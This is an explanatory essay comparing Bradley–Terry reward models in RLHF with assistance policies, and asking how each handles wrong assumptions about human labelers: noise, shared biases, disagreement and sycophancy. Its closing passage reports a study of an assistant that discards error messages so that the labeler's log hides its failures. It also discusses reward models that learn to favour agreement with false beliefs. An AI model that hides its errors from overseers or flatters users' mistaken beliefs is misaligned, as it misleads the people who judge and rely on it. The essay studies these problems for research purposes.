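# Human models in Bradley–Terry reward learning and in assistance policies, and which fails sooner when the model is wrong

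## Two ways for a machine to learn what people want

In reward learning, a machine learning system works out what people want from what they choose, say and do. Engineers use it when nobody can write the goal down as a formula. A robot that scrambles eggs, for example, would need a measure of a good scrambled egg in terms of its own sensor readings. It is hard to see how anyone would write one, though most people can tell whether scrambled eggs are good.

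Behaviour is only indirect evidence of what someone wants. Suppose a person reads two drafts of an email turning down an invitation, one short and dry, the other longer and warmer, and picks the longer one. She may want warmth, but her finger may have slipped, she may pick longer texts out of habit because length looks like effort, or she may have skimmed the short draft and misread it as rude. The pick looks the same in every case. A system that learns from it has to assume something about how what people want affects what they choose. That assumption is its human model, a probability distribution over what a person does, given the situation and what they want.

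Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a model of the human only in training, as one fixed formula, while an assistance policy uses one at every move to interpret what the user has just done and predict what the user will do next.

### Learning from comparisons

RLHF has three steps. First, people called labelers compare two outputs and mark the better one. Engineers then fit a reward model to those judgments. The reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that gives each output a score. Fitting it minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, which raises the scores of outputs that labelers preferred. Finally, reinforcement learning uses the score as the reward, the quantity that training tries to maximise. It tries outputs, scores them, and adjusts a policy until the policy's outputs score highly. A policy is a rule that maps what a system has observed to what it does. For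 a chatbot, the observation is the conversation so far and the action is the next reply.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that this can take little human time. Contractors watched pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, from Atari games and simulated robotics. For each pair, they marked the clip they preferred, called it a tie or said that they could not compare the two. Each answer took three to five seconds. Each experiment with human feedback used between half an hour and five hours of the contractors' time, and about an hour was enough to train new behaviours such as a backflip, for which it is hard to write a reward by hand. The three steps ran at the same time, so the contractors kept seeing new clips from the policy as it learned.

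Labelers give no more feedback once training stops. If the woman in the example picked the longer draft out of habit, the scores still reflect that habit, and the policy favors longer drafts even for users who never labelled anything.

### Learning while helping

An assistance policy starts an interaction without knowing the user's goal. It assigns a probability to each goal the user might have and revises those probabilities after everything the user does. While it is still uncertain, it has to act by helping with the most likely goal, holding back or asking the user. The reward parameters, written θ, are the unknown quantities that specify what the person wants.

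*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the idea with a small game. A player crosses a grid of 49 squares to fetch an item such as wood, food or gold, and has to open a door to leave each square. The assistant sees the player's moves but not the goal, and opens the door it predicts the player will want next. In trials with computer science graduate students, it cut the number of actions by more than half. An assistant that opened doors at random would have saved only 25%, and one that knew the goal from the start would have saved 78%.

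To guess the next door, the assistant needs some idea of how a player with each goal would walk. Fern and colleagues first assumed that players mostly take near-optimal routes, then updated that assumption after each trial using the routes players took. Players who wandered still saved about half their actions. This is only limited evidence that an assistant can tolerate a slightly wrong human model, because in this game opening the wrong door leaves the player no worse off than doing nothing.

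*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) takes on a harder setting. It trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft, where θ is the finished house and there are more than 10^400 possibilities. In one episode the assistant builds the walls too tall. The user breaks a single block, and the assistant infers the right height and removes the other extra blocks. If the user had broken that block by accident, an assistant that interpreted the action the same way would presumably have removed a row of wall that the user wanted.

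What an assistant infers from an action also depends on its model of the user's whole way of acting, including what the user would have done with a different goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) uses a block-building task in which the user has one of two target shapes in mind and can often place the next block either to the side or on top. A block on top is evidence for one shape only to the extent that a user with the other shape in mind would have been less likely to put it there.

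Laidlaw and colleagues write that assistance, unlike RLHF, requires a human model that can predict how a person responds to the AI's actions. RLHF does not require predicting those responses, but it still has a human model, which is easy to overlook because it is one line of algebra.

### The standard model of choice

That line of algebra comes from Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that people choose an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value times a constant β:

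$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

Here r(c) is what option c is worth to the person, and the sum runs over all the options. The constant β measures how reliably the person picks what is better for them. At β = 0 every exponential equals 1, so the person chooses uniformly at random. As β goes to infinity, the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1.

With two options, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one option is the logistic function of β times the difference in scores. If the warm draft is worth one point more than the dry one, a person with β = 1 picks it about 73% of the time, and a person with β = 5 picks it more than 99% of the time.

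Standard reward learning sets β to 1, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out. Choices alone cannot correct that setting, because doubling every value and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. To estimate β, an engineer needs some options whose values are already known.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives one argument for this formula. It assumes that an observer knows only that a person's average reward falls short of the best possible by some fixed amount. Many patterns of choice fit that description. The Boltzmann distribution is the most random of them and builds in no further assumption about the person. The larger the shortfall, the smaller its β.

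*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects that other models of noisy choice are just as plausible, such as the random-utility models common in marketing research, which assume that people maximise values that shift a little at random each time. The choice of model seems to matter little, at least for paired comparisons. The best-known rival to Bradley–Terry, the Thurstone–Mosteller model, replaces the logistic curve with one from the normal distribution, and the fitted results are usually very similar (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*). The call in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* for richer models of how people fall short of rationality is harder to dismiss, because people also err in ways that neither curve describes.

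### Noise, bias and misspecification

Noise is error that averages out over many choices. If a labeler sometimes clicks the wrong button, the drafts she prefers will still win more often over a few hundred comparisons. Christiano and colleagues allowed for such mistakes by assuming that labelers answer at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers will be right by luck, so this amounts to assuming a 5% error rate even when one clip is obviously better.

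Bias is error that pushes in one direction, so it does not average out. If a labeler mistakes length for effort, a thousand more comparisons only give the reward model more evidence that length is valuable. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulates biases such as short-sightedness, where a person chooses the immediate reward and ignores what follows. If the person does this consistently, an observer who expects small random mistakes around good long-term plans will conclude that the person does not care about the future.

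Lowering β can limit the damage, although it does not describe such a person accurately, because it makes them less reliable in every direction at once. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that a Boltzmann model with a learned β approximates many known biases well enough to improve the inferred reward. A plausible reason is that a system with a low β draws weaker conclusions from each choice, including the misleading ones. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies β between comparisons so that judgments likely to reflect a bias count for less. Common practice is cruder. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, assumes a Bradley–Terry teacher and no knowledge of the kind of irrationality involved, and acknowledges that this could lead to poor inference.

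A human model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters would make it match real behaviour. It is also misspecified when a parameter is fixed at the wrong value, such as a β set too high. According to *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, setting β too high is especially harmful because the system treats careless choices as deliberate.

The statistician Ralph Bradley, after whom the Bradley–Terry model is partly named, gives an example of a model error that no parameter setting can fix. His *Paired Comparisons* (1982) revisits a 1952 experiment in which two judges compared roast pork from pigs raised on three diets. Each judge compared every pair of diets five times, so each diet came up ten times per judge.

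| Diet | Wins with judge 1 | Wins with judge 2 | Wins in the pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 8 of 20 |
| 2 | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 12 of 20 |
| 3 | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 10 of 20 |

When the judges' data are pooled, the diets look similar and a statistical test finds no clear difference between them, but the judges disagreed sharply about diet 1. A model with one score per diet cannot represent that disagreement. It predicts near-indifference instead, which describes neither judge. This can happen even if neither judge made a mistake, because the model wrongly assumes that they share the same tastes.

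Bradley adds that in his long experience with food and consumer tests, the model usually fits well. When it didn't, he often found that one or more products had a characteristic the others lacked, which may have swayed judgments whenever those products were compared. A conspicuously longer draft could sway a labeler's judgment in the same way.

### Where the two designs come from

The choice formula is much older than either design. Ernst Zermelo published it in the late 1920s for rating chess players, as Hamilton and colleagues recount, and Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Bradley's interest came from taste testing, where judges tire quickly and find it easier to consider a few samples at a time. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived a more general version from an axiom implying that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. For example,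 if a diner picks fish twice as often as steak, adding soup to the menu must not change that ratio. Under the axiom, every option has a positive worth, and people choose it with probability proportional to that worth. If the worth is the exponential of β times a reward, this gives the Boltzmann formula, which reduces to Bradley–Terry when there are only two options.

Assistance has a shorter history. Fern and colleagues formalised it in 2014 as a hidden-goal problem, in which the user is part of the environment, with habits the assistant can learn. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) made the user a second player. Both players receive the same reward, but only the human knows at the start what it is, so the human has a reason to teach. In the paper's example, someone making coffee while a robot watches would teach it more by explaining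 the steps and showing where the spare supplies are than by making the cup as efficiently as possible. This model became the basic form of what researchers now call an assistance game. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues brought comparison-based learning to deep neural networks and remarked that their method could count as a special case of this framework, in which the human can only state preferences.

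### What "fragile" will mean

Both designs rest on a guess about how people choose, and the guess is always somewhat wrong. It is not obvious which design this harms more. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, studied a robot that helps a person who is still learning which of several options gives the highest reward. If the person uses their actions purely as signals, the pair can learn as well as possible when the robot decodes them correctly, but can do arbitrarily badly when it uses the wrong code. That suggests a wrong model can do more damage to an assistance policy. But an assistant may be able to notice its mistake when the user objects, whereas a labeler's habit, once it is in a reward model, shapes the training of a policy that may serve millions of people.

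A design is more fragile the more value it loses for a given error in its human model. Value is reward measured by what the person actually wants, and the loss is the difference between what the system achieves with a correct human model and what it achieves with the wrong one. Which design is more fragile may well depend on the error, since a design that loses little when its model omits random slips can still lose a lot when its model omits a habit.

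## How a Bradley–Terry reward model absorbs labeler noise

A Bradley–Terry reward model tolerates random slips better than any other kind of labeler error. It predicts what share of labelers will pick each draft. Unless one draft is vastly better, it predicts that some labelers will pick the worse one, so a wrong label doesn't contradict the model. Many random slips shrink the difference in score between two drafts, but under fairly mild conditions they don't reverse it.

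### Two routes to the formula

One route starts from Boltzmann rationality. If A and B are the only options and β is 1, the chance of choosing A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}} = \sigma(r(A) - r(B))$$

where σ is the logistic function. Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by the exponential of r(A) gives the second. Only the difference between the scores is left.

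The other route starts from mistakes. Suppose a labeler perceives each draft's value plus some error, and always picks the draft that looks better. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, show that this also produces the Bradley–Terry formula if the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, with the same spread for every draft. To see why, write Δ for r(A) − r(B) and suppose the error on A is x. The labeler picks A if the error on B is below x + Δ, which for a standard Gumbel distribution has probability exp(−e^(−(x+Δ))). Averaging over all values of x, and substituting u = e^(−x), gives

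$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-x} e^{-e^{-x}} e^{-e^{-(x+\Delta)}}\,dx = \int_0^{\infty} e^{-u(1+e^{-\Delta})}\,du = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}} = \sigma(\Delta)$$

With normally distributed errors, the same argument leads to the Thurstone–Mosteller model. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) generalises further by letting each response's score follow a distribution of any shape. Bradley–Terry is the special case in which every distribution is a Gumbel distribution of one fixed shape.

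In the first route, each labeler's choice is random, while in the second, as Sun and colleagues set it up, each labeler decides in a fixed way and the randomness comes from which labeler gets the pair. So if 27 of 100 labelers pick B, the formula fits equally well whether those 27 chose it by mistake or prefer it.

### Fitting the scores

To fit the scores, engineers take the probability that the model assigned to each answer the labelers gave, and minimise the sum of the negative logarithms:

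$$L(r) = -\sum \log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

Suppose 100 labelers compare the warm draft with the dry one and 73 prefer the warm one. When the model is fitted, each of those 73 labels pushes the gap between the two scores up in proportion to 1 − σ(gap), and each of the other 27 pushes it down in proportion to σ(gap). These effects balance when σ(gap) is 0.73, so the fitted gap is ln(0.73/0.27) = 0.99. Without the 27 dissenting labels, no finite gap would minimise the loss, and the scores would move apart until a penalty on large weights or the end of training stopped them.

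If 10% of answers are random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the predicted share for the warm draft becomes 0.05 + 0.9σ(gap), and setting that to 0.73 gives a gap of 1.13. The order of the drafts stays the same and only the scale changes. The adjustment matters more for glaring mistakes. If one clip scores 10 points above another and a labeler picks the worse one, that label adds about 10 to the unadjusted loss, and would add more if the gap were wider. Under the 10% assumption, no label can add more than about 3.

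Sun and colleagues point out that each chatbot reply typically appears in only one comparison, so N replies come with N/2 labels. By contrast, the chatbot arena, where people vote between the answers of competing language models, had 1.7 million votes on 130 models, so each model appeared in more than 26,000 comparisons on average. With one label per pair, labeling errors have to average out across different replies. A reward model turns each reply into a list of numerical features and gives similar scores to replies with similar features, so correct labels on a hundred warm refusals can outweigh a mistaken label on another. Sun and colleagues prove that the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate, if the true reward varies smoothly with the features, training comes close enough to the best possible fit, and the labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

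### What the formula assumes about labelers

That requirement amounts to several assumptions:

- All labelers use one scale of value. If 73% prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, the gaps add up to 1.99 and the formula predicts that 88% will prefer A to C. It cannot represent a circle in which most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.
- Errors are independent. If a labeler misreads the instructions and then judges forty pairs accordingly, the loss treats this as forty separate accidents.
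- The noise is the same everywhere. Judging a page of legal advice is supposed to be no more error-prone than judging a one-line greeting.
- It makes no difference who labels. The formula has no term for the labeler, which is why it failed on Bradley's two pork judges.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* proposes relaxing the last of these assumptions by letting a score distribution have two peaks, one for each camp of labelers. The third assumption gets less attention, but it affects what a policy learns because the amount of noise determines the scale of the reward.

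### Why the scale is arbitrary but still matters

The labels don't provide enough information to separate β from the size of the reward, so strong preferences with many slips can lead to the same scores as mild preferences with few. The zero point is also arbitrary, because adding 5 to every score doesn't change the differences between them. Christiano and colleagues therefore normalized the scores to a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation before reinforcement learning.

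For some purposes, the scale of the scores doesn't matter. In best-of-N sampling, a system generates N replies and keeps the one with the highest score, which is the same reply whether the scores run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 1,000. Sun and colleagues argue from this that a reward model only has to rank replies correctly. If so, Bradley–Terry is just one option, and an ordinary classifier that separates preferred from rejected replies could also work.

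I think of reinforcement learning as the harder case for that argument.

 RLHF usually maximises the expected reward minus a penalty, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, write as

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL divergence measures how far the output probabilities of the policy π have moved from those of the starting policy, and λ sets how heavily the objective penalizes that movement. The penalty is needed because scores become unreliable for outputs unlike those that labelers saw. The best policy under this objective multiplies each reply's starting probability by the exponential of r/λ and rescales the results to sum to 1, so the size of the reward affects the policy.

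Suppose the starting policy writes warm and dry refusals equally often, and λ is 1. With a gap of 0.99, the trained policy writes the warm one 73% of the time, which matches the labelers' own split. With a gap of 1.13, it does so 76% of the time. If more careful labelers had preferred the warm one 95% of the time, the gap would be 2.94 and the policy would write it 95% of the time. Noisy labels therefore move the policy less far from its starting point. A β that is wrong by the same factor everywhere is nearly harmless, because engineers have to choose λ anyway and can lower it to compensate. Halving λ has the same effect as doubling every reward.

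No single λ can correct for noise that varies by topic. Suppose labelers pick the better of two greetings 95% of the time but the better of two legal answers only 73% of the time, because legal advice is hard to judge. The difference in quality is the same in both pairs. At a λ of 1, the policy in the example would still give the worse greeting 5% of the time and the worse legal answer 27% of the time, even though the reward model ranks both pairs correctly.

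### What random flips do

Now suppose that some accident, such as a misclick, reverses a fraction ε of the labels. If a share p of labelers would have picked A, the share that appears to pick A is

$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p), \quad \text{so} \quad p' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1 - 2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If votes for A and votes for B are flipped at the same rate ε, regardless of what the drafts contain, the majority stays on the same side as long as ε is below one half. At ε = 0.2, a 73% majority becomes 64% and the fitted reward gap falls from 0.99 to 0.57.

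This guarantee covers only pairs that labelers compare directly. Flips shrink large gaps proportionally more than small ones, so the fitted scores can put other pairs in the wrong order, depending on which comparisons labelers make. Suppose draft A is worth 0.1 and draft B is worth 0, and labelers never compare the two. They compare B only with an excellent draft worth 5. They compare A only with a middling draft worth 2.5, which they also compare with the excellent draft. At ε = 0.2, and with unlimited labels, the fitted scores put B 1.36 below the excellent draft and A 2.22 below it, which ranks B above A. A falls further because its distance is the sum of two smaller gaps that shrank less. Building the right flip rate into the formula, as Christiano and colleagues tried to do with their 10%, removes this distortion.

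Flips also increase the number of comparisons needed. A flip rate of ε multiplies the majority's lead by 1 − 2ε, while the scatter in the labels stays about the same for closely matched drafts. Detecting the lead as reliably as before therefore takes roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons, which is 1.2 times as many at a 5% flip rate, 4 times at 25% and 25 times at 40%.

### Noisy labels in experiments

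Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human labelers, so they knew the "true" reward of every reply. They fitted much smaller reward models to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then used each model for best-of-N sampling, with up to 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average true reward it achieved. In the noiseless version, the better reply always won its comparison. In the noisy version, they drew each label at random using the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels.

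The true reward grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, both with and without noise. For the two model sizes that Aouad and colleagues tested both ways, this curve explained about 99% of the variation without noise and about 95% to 96% with it. They suspect that noisy labels need more samples before the noise averages out.

A one-third error rate in the labels is less harmful than it sounds, because under the Bradley–Terry formula errors are most common between replies of nearly equal value, where picking the worse one matters little. Flipping the same share of labels uniformly at random would make many more of the easy comparisons wrong. The noise also matched the formula in the loss exactly, which real labelers' errors won't. The curve's fit shows that reward kept growing in the same pattern, but it doesn't measure how much reward was lost to the noise.

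The curve suggests that losing data is tolerable when the dataset is large. If the curve holds, cutting the labels from 300,000 to 75,000 removes only about a fifth of the improvement gained between 600 and 300,000.

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, tested the effect of noise using preference data from the Unified-Feedback collection. They compared a plain Bradley–Terry reward model with their own version, which keeps the Bradley–Terry loss but builds each score from a small number of active features that can only add to it. The features and their weights are random quantities, so the model can represent uncertainty about them. Both versions used Gemma 2B, a small language model. The table gives each model's accuracy on held-out comparisons from the same collection.

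| Reward model | Training labels | Accuracy without added noise | Accuracy with 25% label noise | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 40,000 | 68.8% | 66.0% | 2.8 |
| Bayesian non-negative | 40,000 | 74.2% | 71.8% | 2.4 |
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 400,000 | 72.1% | 69.5% | 2.6 |
| Bayesian non-negative | 400,000 | 77.0% | 74.4% | 2.6 |

The losses are small. If 25% noise means that a quarter of the labels are reversed, then by the rule of thumb above, 400,000 noisy labels are worth about 100,000 clean ones. The plain model's accuracy is between 68.8% and 72.1%, as this estimate implies.

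Duan and colleagues present their Bayesian model as more resilient to noise, and at a 40% noise rate they report an improvement of up to 16.7% over the plain model. Their table shows that the Bayesian model is more accurate throughout but loses about as much accuracy to noise as the plain one. The difference between the models is clearer on HHH Alignment, a test set unlike the training data. With 40,000 labels, noise lowered the plain model's accuracy there from 70.3% to 61.5% and the Bayesian model's from 83.6% to 78.3%. With 400,000 labels, it lowered the plain model's accuracy only from 73.4% to 73.3%. So noise can reduce accuracy much more on unfamiliar text than on familiar text, and in this case more data made up for nearly all of the loss.

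### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

The standard design is still a language model with a Bradley–Terry head, a final layer that turns the model's features into a single score. Zhang and colleagues, for example, add a second head that uses the same features to predict ratings for attributes such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. Such ratings are scarcer than plain comparisons, and a separate model trained only on them was weak enough to lower the combined score in their best-of-N test. Training both heads together avoided this.

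Other versions change the loss. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, a reward model for chatbots that play fictional characters, object that the plain loss treats every pair alike, whether the chosen reply is slightly better or far better. They subtract a margin M from the gap:

$$L = -\sum \log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}) - M\big)$$

A larger margin, M, makes the loss push the two scores further apart. Older methods needed labelers to say how much better the chosen reply was. Fang and colleagues instead compute M from how much more likely the language model is to generate the chosen reply than the rejected one. When the rejected reply is more likely, M is low and the label has less influence. This can weaken the effect of labelers' slips, but it also reduces the influence of correct labels that are surprising. Fang and colleagues report a 13% improvement over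 the plain Bradley–Terry model in ranking role-play replies.

Generative judges depart further from the Bradley–Terry formula. A generative judge is a language model that writes a critique of two responses and then names the better one. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), these judges are usually trained with reinforcement learning that rewards them for naming the response the label favors. If 73% of the labels for a pair favor response A, a judge gets the most reward by naming A every time, so training preserves the majority's choice but does not reward the judge for expressing how large the majority was.

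Generative judges are not clearly more accurate than Bradley–Terry models. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* lists results for two reward models of equal size from the AI company DeepSeek. The generative judge averages 69.9 across four benchmarks and the Bradley–Terry model averages 68.6, but each scores higher on two of the four.

A judge can also reach the right verdict for bad reasons, since there are only two verdicts and a guess is right half the time. Wang and colleagues compared judges' critiques with ones that people had written for the same responses, and found that 20% to 30% of correct verdicts came with a flawed critique. Rewarding only the verdict reinforces the flawed critiques along with the sound ones. They therefore add a reward when a critique's main points match those of a human critic, so that training uses the labeler's reasons as well as the choice.

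## Labeler errors that a Bradley–Terry model turns into reward

The Bradley–Terry loss has no term for bias. If labelers consistently favor something, the fitted scores rise with it, whether or not anyone would want it on reflection. Suppose a draft is worth r to the labelers, but each extra hundred words makes it look b points better than it is. With ℓ for length in hundreds of words, the chance that a labeler picks draft A over draft B is

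$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B) + b\,[\ell(A) - \ell(B)]\big)$$

The scores that fit these labels best are r + bℓ, and they fit perfectly, so the engineers can't detect the bias from the loss. Random flips leave the majority preferring the better draft, but a shared bias can make the majority prefer the worse one. If b is 0.5 and two drafts are equally good but one is 200 words longer, the longer one wins 73% of the time. The observed share will usually fall within 9 points of 73% with 100 labels and within 1 point with 10,000, so collecting more labels doesn't move it toward 50%, the correct share for two equally good drafts.

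### Labelers who want different things

Scores can also mislead when labelers have different tastes, as Bradley's two pork judges did. The table shows a case with three replies and two groups of labelers, who always pick the reply worth more to them.

| | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to 55% of labelers | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Value to the other 45% | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mean value | 5.5 | 1.0 | 0.225 |
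| Comparisons won | 55% | 72.5% | 22.5% |

A beats each of B and C 55% of the time. B beats C every time, because both groups rank it above C. If labelers see all three pairs equally often, B wins the most comparisons and gets the highest score, although A is worth more than five times as much on average.

The reason is in the loss. At its minimum, a small change in any score makes no difference, which requires that for every reply i

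$$\sum_{j \neq i} \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij}$$

where p_ij is the share of labelers who prefer i to j. The left side adds up the wins that the model predicts for reply i, and the right side adds up its actual wins. A reply with a higher score has more predicted wins, so the reply with the most actual wins must have the highest score. Solving the equations with A's score set to 0 gives 0.53 for B and −0.99 for C. These scores get each reply's total right and the individual pairs wrong. They predict that B beats A 63% of the time, when in fact A beats B.

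Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove this for any number of options. They use the name hidden context for anything that affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the labeler is. They show that with hidden context, Bradley–Terry training ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by their average share of wins against the others. The theorem assumes unlimited labels, equal sampling of all pairs, a model flexible enough to give any option any score, and a small penalty on large scores. Political theorists have long known that Borda count can pass over an option that beats every other option head-to-head, as Reply A does. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this defect among those that RLHF inherits.

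The ranking depends partly on which pairs the engineers show and how often. If they never asked anyone to compare B with C, reply A would come first, 0.20 points above the others.

Differences between labelers don't distort the ranking if they affect every option alike. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the scores rank options by mean value when the deviations from the mean are independent, follow the same distribution for every option, and don't have an unusual shape. The example badly violates the same-distribution condition, because the groups disagree strongly about A and not at all about B.

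B isn't obviously the wrong answer, though. Borda count gives little weight to extreme values, and whether that is a fault depends on the case. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on their votes removes this information, which spares most users a small annoyance but seriously harms a few. But they also concede that it could be dangerous to let the people with the most extreme preferences decide.

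Labels of this kind cannot show which option is best on average, because they don't record how strong a preference is. Suppose the larger group valued A at 1.5 instead of 10. Every comparison would come out the same, but A's mean value would be 0.825, and B really would be best on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of mean values from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

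Borda count also gives labelers a reason to lie. If the larger group claimed to prefer C to B, B's share of wins would fall to 45% and C's would rise to 50%. A would then come first with 55%, as that group wanted.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of scores for each reply. One version gives each reply a mean μ and a spread s, and sets the chance of preferring A to

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

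where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is the Thurstone–Mosteller curve with a separate spread for every reply. Another version, the categorical one, assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible scores. A wide distribution suggests that something outside the model's input is affecting the labels.

They tested both versions on a dataset in which labelers chose the more helpful reply for half the labels and the more harmless reply for the other half. The reward model isn't given the question each labeler was answering. They then scored pairs of replies to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing harm, and counted how often the harmful reply got the higher score.

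| Reward model | Labels | Harmful reply scores higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

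The improvement came from the cautious rule, since learning a distribution did not help by itself. The rule ranks each reply by a score near the bottom of its distribution (the 1% quantile), so a reply has to look acceptable on both criteria to rank well.

That rule is an assumption about what to do when labelers disagree. It makes sense if a low score means harm. In the three-reply example, it would rank B first again, because A is worth nothing to 45% of labelers. It would also leave out the Pell Grant information, because the low scores come from the high-income majority, who find it annoying.

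Another remedy is to record who gave each label and fit separate scores, or at least some separate parameters, for each labeler. The two groups in the example would then correctly get different scores for A. Someone still has to combine the scores before training one policy for everybody. Averaging them assumes that a point means the same to every labeler, which is a stronger assumption about people than any in the standard loss.

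### Biases that labelers share

Fitting separate scores doesn't remove a bias that all labelers share. The two most studied biases of this kind are preferences for longer responses and for agreement.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the one that then led a standard leaderboard. For each question in a set of school mathematics problems, they compared a wrong answer with a correct one of about the same length, roughly 170 to 180 words. They then had a language model pad the correct answer to an average of 477 words and compared it with the same wrong answer. Padding doesn't change which answer is right, but it changed the results for all five reward models. The oldest did no better than chance before padding and picked the correct answer far more often after it. Several newer models erred the other way and scored padded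 correct answers below short wrong ones. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

Scores can also follow other surface features, such as the paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text examined in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026). Fein and colleagues found that putting "I'm not entirely sure" in front of a correct answer lowered the accuracy of five reward models by 22.6% on average. All five also tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it was hedged.

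Such results don't prove that labelers have the same biases. Longer answers may often be better, and a reward model may pick up length as a shortcut from labelers who were judging substance. *BiasReducer* (2026) offers a way to check by collecting human votes on pairs in which one answer is at least 1.3 times as long as the other and has at least as much formatting, then keeping the pairs where people voted for the shorter one. A reward model that favored length alone would get all of these wrong. An error affects the policy in much the same way whether it came from the labelers or the learning process, but only better labeling can fix the labelers' part.

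Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it is false. Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that it tends to increase with model size. In 2024, Sharma and colleagues found direct evidence that labelers favor agreement. In existing preference data, people were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

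Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when labelers' preference for replies that agree with the user ends up in the reward. For prompts in which the user holds a false belief, they pair a reply that endorses the belief with one that corrects it, and take the log-odds that labelers prefer the endorsing reply. If Bradley–Terry describes the labelers exactly, endorsing replies get a higher average reward than correcting ones precisely when the average of these log-odds across pairs is positive.

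Replies that endorse a false belief can win a majority of votes and still get a lower average reward than replies that correct it. Suppose the endorsing reply gets 60% of the votes in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% in the tenth, where the false belief is obvious. Endorsing replies then get 54% of all votes, but their average log-odds are −0.09, which is their average reward minus that of the correcting replies under the Bradley–Terry model.

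To measure how often reward models score agreement above correction, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a cue such as a tentative wrong answer from the user. They generated 64 endorsing and 64 correcting replies to each and scored them with public reward models. Correcting replies had the higher average score on most prompts, but endorsing replies did on roughly 30% to 40%. Because the researchers instructed a model to endorse or correct, the replies may differ from what a chatbot would write without that instruction.

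Labelers may reward agreement with whatever the user believes, so balancing opposing opinions in the dataset won't remove this bias. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that the problem is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the replies, since that person may hold the misconception in the prompt. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises a related worry that the labeler's own state while judging may bias the labels, which a reward model could learn in the same way.

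### Labelers who see only part of what happened

An unbiased labeler can still reward the wrong thing if they cannot see some of the system's work. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies an assistant that installs software by running commands, while the labeler sees only a log. The assistant can keep its error messages out of the log by discarding them.

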